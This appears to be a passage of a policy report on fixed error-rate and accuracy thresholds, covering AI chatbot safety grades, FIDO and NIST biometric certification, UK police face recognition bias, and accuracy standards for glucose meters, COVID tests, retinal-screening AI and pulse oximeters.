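| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference system's share |

If the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its responses, a chatbot needs a violation rate between 1% and 3% to be graded Good. Ofcom calls this kind of pass mark a benchmarked threshold, as opposed to a prescribed threshold, which is fixed in advance. A benchmarked threshold partly corrects for the difficulty of the test. Harder prompts will usually raise the violation rates of both the chatbot and the reference system, so the ratio between them should change less than either rate does.

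The grade is also attainable by design, since at least two existing models perform at about the reference level. But basing the grade on existing models is also its weak point. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that MLCommons itself cautions that the grades are relative and not an absolute measure of safety. If every chatbot gave dangerous advice, an average one would still be graded Good. A chatbot's grade can also change even if its behavior stays the same. If better reference models cut the reference rate from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with a steady rate of 1.8% drops from Good to Fair.

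Only the top grade has a fixed limit, which allows fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses. MLCommons calls it the "current ideal goal". All the grades cover single exchanges, not long conversations.

### Value judgements and the case for a fixed number

Besides the choice of metric, test data and acceptable level, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify a fourth value judgement: how to balance several metrics. It is easy to overlook, because a formula can hide it. The *F-score*, for instance, combines precision and recall into one figure:

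F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose melanoma detector A has 95% recall and 40% precision, while detector B has 70% recall and 60% precision. With β = 1, A scores 56% and B scores 65%, so a pass mark of 60% would approve only B. With β = 2, A scores 75% and B scores 68%, so a pass mark of 70% would approve only A. The choice of β may look like a technical detail, yet it decides whether patients get a detector that misses 5% of melanomas or one that misses 30%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore see advantages in reporting the metrics separately, though somebody must then set a limit for each.

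Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work" across all the high-risk uses covered by the EU's AI Act. The Act instead requires makers to list their metrics and justify them in technical documentation. They acknowledge that this duty may be hard to enforce, and that makers may settle for superficial tests, because nobody has a clear account of what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

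A fixed number is clearer than a requirement that performance be "appropriate". A manufacturer knows the target before it spends money on development and can plan a trial around it, as the developer of a retinal-screening program did with goals set in advance. Buyers can compare products that took the same test. An inspector who finds 93% specificity where the rule requires 95% has a much simpler case than one who must argue that 93% is inappropriate.

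The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right that a single number couldn't cover exam marking, policing and skin cancer. The defibrillator goals, which engineers have used for almost 30 years, cover only one task and set a separate figure for each group of rhythms. If a standard leaves the number out, the maker has to make the value judgements instead. For a narrow task with an agreed test, a published number seems preferable, since people can see it and object to it.

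### Who sits on the committees

Manufacturers have an interest in a number that their products can already meet, and a market leader may prefer one that its rivals can't. Committees want manufacturers to take part because manufacturers also know more than anyone else about what is technically possible.

The American defibrillator standard that preceded the AHA's goals was AAMI's *Automatic external defibrillators and remote-control defibrillators* (1993). Of the 33 committee members it lists, 14 worked for companies, including Hewlett-Packard, Laerdal and Physio Control, and one of the two chairs came from Hewlett-Packard. According to the foreword, the aim was a standard for performance levels that "can reasonably be achieved at this time". Richard Kerber, a hospital doctor on the committee, later led the work on the AHA's 1997 goals.

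In Europe, the dispute is about the joint committee writing the standards for the AI Act. According to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, 55% of the committee's 143 members represent companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In *Bias baked in* (2025), the group objects that corporations are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) replies that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that binds all participants. The campaigners later took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who asked the European Commission how it ensures transparency and accountability.

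The committee's accuracy standard will probably not specify acceptable levels of accuracy. The committee's make-up might explain this, since companies benefit from choosing their own levels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation, that European standards bodies usually avoid difficult value judgments.

WHO kept manufacturers out of the group that wrote its tuberculosis profiles. The 45 members came mainly from universities, hospitals, national health programmes and charities, and all had to declare their financial interests. They rated each proposed requirement from 1 to 5, with 80% agreement counting as consensus, and companies could comment on the draft, as anyone could. The group could set ambitious targets because missing a WHO target doesn't take a product off the market. A committee whose number decides what may be sold needs to know what manufacturers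 can build, because otherwise it might set a number that no product can meet.

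## How have fixed error rates worked in biometrics?

Testers of face and fingerprint systems always know the right answer, such as that a phone should accept its owner and reject a stranger. Testers of some other AI systems have to judge whether a post is hateful or whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. Knowing the right answer makes errors easy to count, which helps explain why biometrics has more detailed numeric requirements than other uses of AI.

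The test methods come from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 19795, which covers recognition, defines the error rates and how to calculate them, and lists what a tester should report, such as who the test subjects were and which decision threshold applied. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers *presentation attacks*, in which somebody shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph or a gelatin fingerprint.

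Neither the general part of ISO/IEC 19795 nor ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets a pass mark, though another part of 19795 has a grading scheme for access control. The National Physical Laboratory followed 19795 when it tested the British police software and reported error rates without passing or failing it. When a vendor advertises a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3, buyers learn how the laboratory counted the fakes that got through, but not how many got through.

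### FIDO's four levels

The FIDO Alliance adds numbers to these methods. It certifies the biometric parts of login devices at four levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum test subjects for error rates | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accept rate in the laboratory | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| False reject rate in the laboratory | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| False accept rate the vendor must attest | 0.01% | Optional | 0.01% | Optional |
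| False reject rate the vendor must attest | 5% | Optional | 5% | Optional |
| Success rate of any one kind of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

Level 2 is stricter than Level 1 about fakes, and the plus sign means a larger laboratory test. One clause of the requirements assigns the false accept limits differently from the table, but the document's statistical examples and a real certificate match the table. According to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*, a fingerprint system from the Taiwanese company Elan passed at Level 2 with no false accepts against a limit of 1%. Its false reject rate was 3.6% against a limit of 7%, and fewer than 1% of 2,100 attacks with fakes succeeded.

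In the laboratory, each test subject enrols and then makes ten genuine login transactions, with changes in lighting, finger pressure or pose. The laboratory stores the samples and later compares them with other people's enrolments. This produces many impostor comparisons from few people, since 245 people form 29,890 pairs.

FIDO requires the upper confidence bound on a system's error rate, not just the measured rate, to be below the limit, but it uses 80% confidence instead of the usual 95%. In its simulation of 298,900 comparisons with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the 80% bound was reached at 23 false accepts. A 95% bound would have allowed about 17, and a rule based only on the measured rate would have allowed 29. FIDO says its limits take into account that vendors build their systems to be much stricter than required, to avoid failing by chance. That is plausible, but the certificate doesn't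 show that a particular vendor did so.

FIDO calculates the bound by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws 245 people at random from the 245 test subjects, with repeats, then draws from their comparisons and recalculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times. Because it redraws whole people, one person whom the software often confuses with others will widen the spread of results, so the method partly accounts for the dependence between comparisons that share a person.

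When a test finds no errors, bootstrapping can't give a useful upper bound on the error rate, because every resample also has no errors. FIDO then uses the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper bound at 3 divided by the number of pairs. The minimum of 245 people gives 29,890 pairs and so an upper bound of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. At 80% confidence, the 3 becomes 1.61, and 180 people would be enough. The rule treats the pairs as independent even though each person appears in many of them, so an error-free result isn't corrected for that dependence. For fingerprints, two fingers from each of 123 people also satisfy the minimum.

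The size of the test can determine the pass mark. FIDO has a separate programme for software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. At its higher level, the laboratory tests 100 people, who form 4,950 pairs. If the software makes no errors on those pairs, the 80% confidence bound on its error rate is about 1 in 3,000, which is the limit FIDO set.

### What the vendor attests

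At Levels 1 and 2, the laboratory's 25 subjects are too few to confirm a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, so the vendor has to run its own test with at least 245 subjects, follow FIDO's procedures and submit a report. The laboratory checks the report and compares the vendor's claimed rate with its own result. If the average false accept rate in the laboratory's bootstrap is higher than the vendor's figure, FIDO will not list the vendor's figure in the product's data.

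With 25 people making ten transactions each, the laboratory has at most 6,000 impostor comparisons. A single false accept would give a rate of 1 in 6,000, which is above the claimed 1 in 10,000, so in practice a system passes only if it has none. If the comparisons were independent, a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost always fail, but one with a true rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed rate, would pass about 30% of the time.

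Vendors can also attest to stricter rates, down to 1 in 100,000. One reason to do so is that each extra enrolled finger gives an impostor another chance:

combined false accept rate = 1 − (1 − false accept rate for one finger)^(number of fingers)

FIDO limits the combined error rate for all the fingers a phone stores to 1 in 10,000, so a phone that stores five needs a rate of about 1 in 50,000 for each. Outsiders may find it hard to examine the evidence behind a certificate, because the laboratory can give its report only to FIDO and the vendor, and only the vendor can share it with others.

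### Limits on fakes

The laboratory tests 14 kinds of fake. Six are simple enough for an amateur to make in a day, such as a printed photograph of a face. The other eight take up to a week or need more skill or better source material, such as gelatin fingerprints, paper masks and videos of the victim. The laboratory makes a fake of each kind for each of 15 people and tries it ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind. The 7% limit allows at most ten of these to succeed, and the 15% limit at most 22.

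A system has to meet the limit for each kind of fake separately. If 13 kinds never worked and a 14th worked half the time, the average success rate would be less than 4%, but an attacker would only need the 14th. However, FIDO uses the measured rate for this limit, without a confidence bound. If attempts were independent, a system that a certain fake fools 10% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of meeting the 7% limit for that fake.

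These limits are far looser than the limit on false accepts. A system is allowed to accept a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the owner once in 10,000 transactions, but a fake about once in 14 at Level 2. FIDO gives the example of a device that allows five biometric transactions before it asks for a PIN. If the five tries were independent, a fake with a 7% chance on each would get in about 30% of the time. At Level 1, where the chance is 15%, it would get in about 56% of the time. The limit on fakes, rather than the 1 in 10,000, is therefore the one that applies to a thief with a photograph of the owner.

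FIDO has changed its limits several times. Its January 2018 draft allowed success rates of up to 20% for most of the fakes tested and up to 50% for the rest. A 2020 revision replaced both limits with 7%, and in 2021 FIDO added the easier 15% level. FIDO loosened the limit on false rejects from 3% in a 2017 draft to 5% in 2020, and it now allows 7% in the smaller laboratory tests.

### NIST's move to 1 in 10,000

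NIST's 2017 guidelines required a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or better, ten times looser than the 2025 limit. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST made the change to align its guidelines with other standards that had advanced since 2017. FIDO's was probably one of them, since its August 2017 draft already had a minimum of 245 test subjects. This reason is based on existing industry practice rather than an estimate of the harm from a false match.

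The guidelines have always required biometrics to be used with a physical device, such as a phone or a security key. An impostor needs the owner's device as well as a false match, so either limit is safer than it would be if the biometric were used alone.

Verifying the stricter limit takes ten times as many comparisons. If testers count every pair of people, as FIDO does, that requires only about three times as many people (245 instead of 78), because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

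NIST's requirement that every demographic group meet the limit is harder to verify. FIDO has an optional test that compares three age groups, two genders and three groups of skin tones, and the false reject rate must be below 6% in each group. The test doesn't compare false accept rates, and its samples would be too small to check them against NIST's limit. A group of 60 people forms 1,770 pairs, so even a test with no errors could only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 590. A FIDO certificate therefore doesn't prove that a product meets NIST's limit for every group, even if the product passed the optional test.

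### Published error rates without a pass

NIST also runs a continuing evaluation of face recognition software, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images it keeps private. For one-to-one comparison, it publishes how often each algorithm rejects the right person when the decision threshold is set to give a stated false match rate. NIST does not pass or fail the algorithms, so each buyer has to decide what is good enough. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the leading algorithms have changed but differences between demographic groups remain.

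NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found that, at a single decision threshold, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software gives a detailed example. Its figures are the share of searches that returned a false match when the person was not in the database:

| Decision threshold | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
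|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Raising the threshold greatly reduced the risk of a wrong lead, but the system then missed people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90 there were no false matches for any group, while recall was 99.0% for Asian men and 83.0% for Black men.

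The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The differences in false positives at 0.85 were not significant, but the study had only 60 Black women, and differences are harder to detect in a small sample. The same caution applies to tests of live facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, a test of the Metropolitan Police's system found no significant bias at medium thresholds, where the system made eight false positives. Eight errors are too few to compare several groups usefully. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* also reports no significant differences at the two higher of its three thresholds.

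### From the laboratory to real use

A published test result may be for a different version of the software from the one a customer runs. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec says that upgrades since then have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, and that it has completely replaced the part that finds faces in a picture. The police could have learned little about their own version from a good result for the newest one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told MPs that the laboratory's tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

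Test subjects are also more cooperative than the people in police pictures. Police searches use pictures from CCTV, dashcams, doorbell cameras and social media. The National Physical Laboratory used images of 401 people recruited from acting and extras agencies and from the police cadets. Some took selfies in poses of their choice, and many pictures had uneven lighting, but all the faces were in focus with the eyes visible. The photographer retook any blurred pictures taken on the police-style smartphone.

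FIDO likewise tests adults who know the system, may practise beforehand and want to succeed. That is closer to how people use their own phones, but it leaves out children and first-time users. The laboratory doesn't have to test surroundings that only make false rejects more common, so a device may reject its owner more often in daily use than it did in the certification test.

The list of fakes also has gaps. FIDO defines a third, harder class of attack, which includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and sophisticated deepfakes, but does not require laboratories to test for it. FIDO also excludes fingerprint moulds made by pressing a finger into silicone. The list includes simpler deepfakes, but only when the attacker shows them to the camera on a screen.

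In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video into the software. For remote identity checks, FIDO requires the vendor to document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documents without attacking the product. FIDO expects to revise its classes as more people learn how to mount attacks. Until FIDO revises them, a product can stay certified while attacks that once needed an expert become easy.

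### The police database and its threshold

The British police case shows what can happen when no rule fixes an acceptable error rate. Police forces have used face search on the Police National Database for more than a decade, and the Home Office upgraded the software in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey, Home Office tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's independent tests in winter 2023.

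Its results led the police chiefs to raise the decision threshold in autumn 2024, but they soon reversed the change when forces objected to losing leads. The chiefs' documents record the complaint that "a once effective tactic" was now returning results of little use.

The public learned of the bias only in December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard of it only the week before. The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

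The forces' complaint had some basis, because the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a potential match by three-quarters. But how much the police lost depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. On the National Physical Laboratory's clear images, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches. Genuine matches probably score lower on poor street images, so a higher threshold would discard more of them, which supports the forces' complaint.

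But many of the lost leads may have been false. The database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the laboratory used, so the software has far more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. The police could have checked a sample of the lost leads to see which explanation was right, and that would have been a better basis for the decision than the number of leads.

A false match mainly affects the person in the database who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the police image. Who is falsely matched depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people in the search images had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Black women's share of the top-ranked false matches was then 9%, down from 37% when all groups were searched for equally, while white men made up 29% and Asian men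 27%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does. Even so, each search for a Black woman was much more likely to produce a false match than a search for a white man.

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police must look for other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

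The police inspectorate examined these checks at the Home Office's request and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Human checks can catch false matches, but these findings make them a weak reason to accept a higher rate of false matches for some groups.

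The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had planned to start operational tests of a replacement in early 2026, and it is unclear whether the finding concerns the old algorithm or the new one.

British law gives the police a general duty to consider equality, but the inspectors found no comprehensive statutory framework for facial recognition. The Home Office promises one in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), along with an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

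If those standards include an error limit, copying NIST's per-comparison limit would not help, because the police program would easily meet it even at a threshold of 0.80. Even if every false match for a Black woman at that setting came from the roughly 30,000 pictures of Black women in the laboratory's database, one false match in each affected search would be only about 1 in 300,000 comparisons. A useful limit for the police would have to apply to whole searches and to each group, and testers would have to check it using street images and a database of realistic size.

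## How have fixed accuracy figures worked for medical devices?

Testers can check a home blood glucose meter against a laboratory measurement of blood from the same finger. Regulators and standards bodies have set accuracy figures for several devices that can be checked in this way, and independent researchers have bought and tested them. Their findings are relevant to medical AI because American regulators review most AI devices by the same route as glucose meters.

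### Blood glucose meters

People with diabetes use blood glucose meters to decide how much insulin to take, so a wrong reading can lead to a dangerous dose. The international standard ISO 15197 has set accuracy requirements for these meters since 2003. ISO (2013) announced a stricter version, which tightened the requirements most for readings above 75 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

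*System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation blood glucose monitoring systems* (Pleus, Baumstark and colleagues, 2020) sets out the current rule. At least 95% of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory result when that result is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% of it otherwise. 99% of readings must also fall in the clinically acceptable zones of an error chart. The maker must show this for three production batches of test strips.

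The standard also fixes the mix of samples, which must come from at least 100 people. 5% of the samples must be at or below 50 mg/dL, 15% between 50 and 80, and so on up to 5% above 400. A maker therefore can't test only the middle of the range, where errors are unlikely. But a meter that misread every sample in the lowest group could still reach 95%, and only the error chart might stop it from passing.

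The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the ISO criteria insufficient to protect home users, partly because of how they treat low readings. FDA's *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020) recommends an error limit of 15% at every glucose level. At a true level of 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, the ISO criteria allow a reading of 75, which looks safe, while FDA's limit allows a reading no higher than 69. FDA also wants ordinary users to do the test themselves with only the instructions.

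| | Permitted error | Share of readings within it | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 15197 (2013 version) | 15 mg/dL below 100 mg/dL, otherwise 15% | 95% | At least 100 |
| FDA guidance (2020) | 15% at all levels | 95%, and 99% within 20% | At least 350 |
| Independent American study (2018) | Same as ISO | About 91%, in each of three studies | About 115 per study |

For *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors* (2018), summarized in the last row, Klonoff, Parkes and colleagues bought 18 meters that FDA had cleared for sale. These represented about 90% of the systems available from 2013 to 2015. Trained staff tested them on 1,035 people, and nobody could tell which results belonged to which meter until the analysis was finished. Six meters passed all three studies, five passed two, three passed one and four passed none.

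Chance can't explain why 12 of the 18 meters failed at least one study. A meter with a true rate of 95% would fail a study of 100 readings about 3% of the time, and at least one of three such studies about 8% of the time. If all 18 meters had been that good, one or two would have failed at least one study.

Accuracy varied widely between meters. According to Klonoff and colleagues, the best meter had 311 of 312 readings within the limit, while the worst had 226 of 320. Some meters were also inconsistent across studies. One scored 96% and 97% in its first two studies and 75% in the third. FDA may have cleared some of the meters under older, looser rules, so a meter that failed could still have met the figure that applied to it. Even so, five of the 18 meters had fewer than 95% of their readings within 20% of the laboratory result (or within 20 mg/dL at low levels).

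European meters did better in a similar test. Pleus and colleagues bought 18 models from pharmacies in eight countries, and 14 met the 95% requirement. Two of those 14 met it exactly, and one of the four that failed missed it by one reading out of 200. The researchers tested only one batch of strips per meter, so some of the 14 might have failed the full three-batch test.

FDA clearance does seem to indicate better accuracy. *A Review of Blood Glucose Monitor Accuracy* (2018), which covers 143 systems, found that cleared meters had about twice the odds of passing the 2013 standard. But clearance is based on a study that the maker submits before the product goes on sale, and the tests of shop-bought meters showed that later performance can fall short. The Diabetes Technology Society, a non-profit, began the American testing programme in 2014 because nobody was checking cleared meters systematically.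 Abbott, a meter manufacturer, provided the initial funding, and one of its two products in the programme's study passed while the other failed.

### Rapid COVID-19 tests

When rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 went on sale in Europe in 2020, most makers could apply the CE mark, which declares that a product meets European requirements, without any outside check. Home tests were a partial exception because a notified body was supposed to assess studies with ordinary users, but national authorities could waive this. No European rule set a minimum sensitivity, and nearly all makers stated a figure above 90%.

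Germany decided that its health system would pay only for tests that met fixed criteria. The maker had to provide studies showing a sensitivity above 80% in people within seven days of their first symptoms, and a specificity above 97%. The test also had to pass a laboratory evaluation run by two government institutes. *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

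The institutes tested each product on almost the same 50 samples, which they had mixed from patients' swabs and frozen in small portions. They measured how much virus each sample contained by counting the cycles of copying that a PCR machine needed to detect the virus. Each extra cycle means roughly half as much virus. A product passed if it detected at least 75% of the 17 or 18 samples that needed 25 cycles or fewer, which were the samples most likely to contain infectious virus.

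Of the 122 products, 96 passed and 26 failed. Four detected none of the 50 samples. All the products came from the official reimbursement list, so their makers should already have documented a sensitivity above 80%. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest that makers may have reached their high figures by choosing samples with a lot of virus or by testing very few samples.

The products that passed varied widely. According to the individual results, the weakest detected 14 of the 50 samples and the best detected 43. In the group with somewhat less virus, products that passed detected between none and 96% of the samples. A buyer who knew only that a test had passed would have missed this difference, though it matters less if the aim is to find the most infectious people.

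The choice of 75% was partly practical. The researchers say it separated weaker products from stronger ones early in the evaluation, so they had seen some results when they chose it. The measure is also coarse because one sample in the deciding group changes a product's score by almost six percentage points.

The evaluation measured only sensitivity. Two other products would have met the limit because they showed a faint line on every sample, even on plain extraction fluid, but the laboratories noticed this and failed them.

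A product that failed lost its place on the German reimbursement list. European law then moved closer to the German approach. Under a regulation that replaced the old directive in May 2022, COVID-19 tests belong to the highest-risk class. A notified body must examine the maker's quality system and technical documents, and EU reference laboratories must test the product's performance and the consistency of its batches. In autumn 2021 an EU expert group endorsed guidance on evaluating these tests. The guidance was to form the basis of *common specifications*, the regulation's technical requirements for such products.

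The regulation also refers to the "state of the art", which Scheiblauer and colleagues describe as the quality that most products reach when tested on the same samples. Because products improve, somebody has to remeasure that level from time to time. This makes it a benchmarked threshold, unlike Germany's 75%, which was prescribed.

### The first AI to diagnose without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best when doctors find the damage early. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild disease. In 2018 it became the first AI system that FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the images.

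*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial. The goals, which IDx discussed with FDA beforehand, were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it until the trial ended.

The researchers enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where staff with no experience of eye photography photographed their eyes after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a central laboratory graded them by majority vote. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software identified 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2%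 and its specificity 90.7%.

Both figures beat their goals, but the formal test was easier to pass than the goals suggest. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. With 198 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore ruled out 75% comfortably but didn't show that the true figure was above 85%, so the product would have failed a rule requiring the lower bound to reach 85%.

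The result also depends on how one counts patients whose pictures the software couldn't use. Staff could take up to three sets of pictures, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more. The software still reported insufficient quality for 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, and the main analysis left out all 33. The table shows how including them changes the raw results, before statistical adjustment.

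| Treatment of the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as "no disease detected" | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Counted as "disease detected" | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If a clinic sends everyone with unusable pictures to an eye doctor, the last row describes the product most fairly, and the product meets both goals. If the clinic sends them home, the middle row applies and sensitivity is below 85%. A rule that sets only a sensitivity and a specificity doesn't settle which row applies, so it should also define what counts as a result.

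Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the expert readers. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which is below the 85% goal but still passes the formal test. Publishing such a worst case shows readers how much the missing data could matter.

An almost identical version of the software had scored 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten points higher than in the trial's ordinary clinics. The researchers give several likely reasons. The clinic staff took poorer pictures than specialists would have, and the trial enrolled patients as they came in, which left less room for favourable selection. In the laboratory study, the experts had also graded the same flat pictures that the software saw, so they could have missed swelling that shows up only in three dimensions.

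In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. On those figures, the 85% goal for the software was higher than the detection rate many patients were getting from a specialist.

Other products have since gone through similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of a rival system with more than 1,200 patients. Accuracy in everyday use is harder to establish. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a report by the maker of IDx-DR that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic that refers only the patients it flags won't learn how many cases the software missed. To find out, someone would have to give a full eye examination to a sample of the patients the software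 cleared.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, measures how much red and infrared light passes through, and uses that to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment also absorbs light. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, quotes a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, a range that usually causes little alarm. Blood samples showed the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

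Oximeters had been subject to a numerical accuracy test all along. Testers lower the oxygen level of healthy volunteers in a laboratory and compare the oximeter's readings with blood samples. They then calculate the root mean square error:

error = √(average of (oximeter reading − blood sample result)²)

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* examined devices that the English health service used for COVID-19 patients at home. It reports that the international standard requires testing on only ten people and has no requirement for skin tone. It also found that the standard's single error figure was insensitive to differences in performance between skin tones that could matter clinically.

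An oximeter can consistently overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin, which could persuade a doctor to send a patient home, with little effect on the error figure that decides whether the product passes. The square of that error equals the square of the average bias plus the variance of the readings around it. Suppose an oximeter's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. It has no bias for nine volunteers with light skin, but reads 1.5 points too high on average for one with dark skin. The error is 2.5 points for the nine, 2.9 for the tenth, and 2.54 for all ten together.

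Tests on healthy volunteers also exclude many of the people who need an oximeter. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device*, which followed the official test method, notes that these tests give no information about patients with low blood pressure or poor circulation in their hands.

Unlike some other studies, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* didn't find a bias by skin tone, but two of the three oximeters tested on critically ill patients missed the figures in FDA's 2013 guidance. The readings were too high mainly in older patients and in those with low oxygen. The estimates for skin tone were very uncertain, and the researchers say that large random errors made a subtle bias harder to detect. The study is weak evidence against a skin tone effect, and better evidence that oximeters that pass with healthy volunteers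 can miss the same figures in intensive care.

FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes a different test. According to the study of the English devices, makers should recruit at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones and take 20 to 24 paired measurements from each. The proposal keeps the overall error figure and adds limits on how much the bias may vary with skin tone. FDA expects that some oximeters already on the market could meet the new criteria without major changes, and it intends to review their updated labels within 30 days. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, and even a final version would not be binding.

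### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Glucose meters, oximeters and most medical AI products reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The maker chooses a similar device already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*, and must show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective, even if the technology differs. The predicate's performance replaces a fixed pass mark, and often no rule sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity.

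Even where FDA has published accuracy figures, it can clear a device that misses them if the device is equivalent to an earlier one. Its glucose meter guidance says that a meter that misses the 95% and 99% figures may still qualify if, for example, other features make up for the lower accuracy. This can be useful, since a slightly less accurate meter that a blind person can use might do more good than a more accurate one that they can't. Buyers therefore can't infer from clearance that a meter met the published figures.

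IDx-DR had no predicate, so it went through De Novo, a separate route for new kinds of device, and it can now serve as a predicate for later products. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor from the same company that works with a cheaper, handheld camera. The camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina. Nobody could have calculated the effect on accuracy without testing, and the company ran a new prospective study at eight primary care clinics, with publicly registered endpoints.

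The 510(k) route doesn't always require a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients first and then run the finished software on them. Many makers of imaging software instead test it on stored images from past patients. This is quicker and cheaper, but it gives them more control over which cases are included and leaves out problems caused by staff taking poor images.

Comparing devices tested on different data can mislead. The retinal software IDx-DR scored 97% on laboratory images and 87% in clinics. If a competitor scored 92% on those laboratory images, it would look five points better than IDx-DR's clinical result, despite doing five points worse on the same images. A fair comparison requires testing both products on the same patients.

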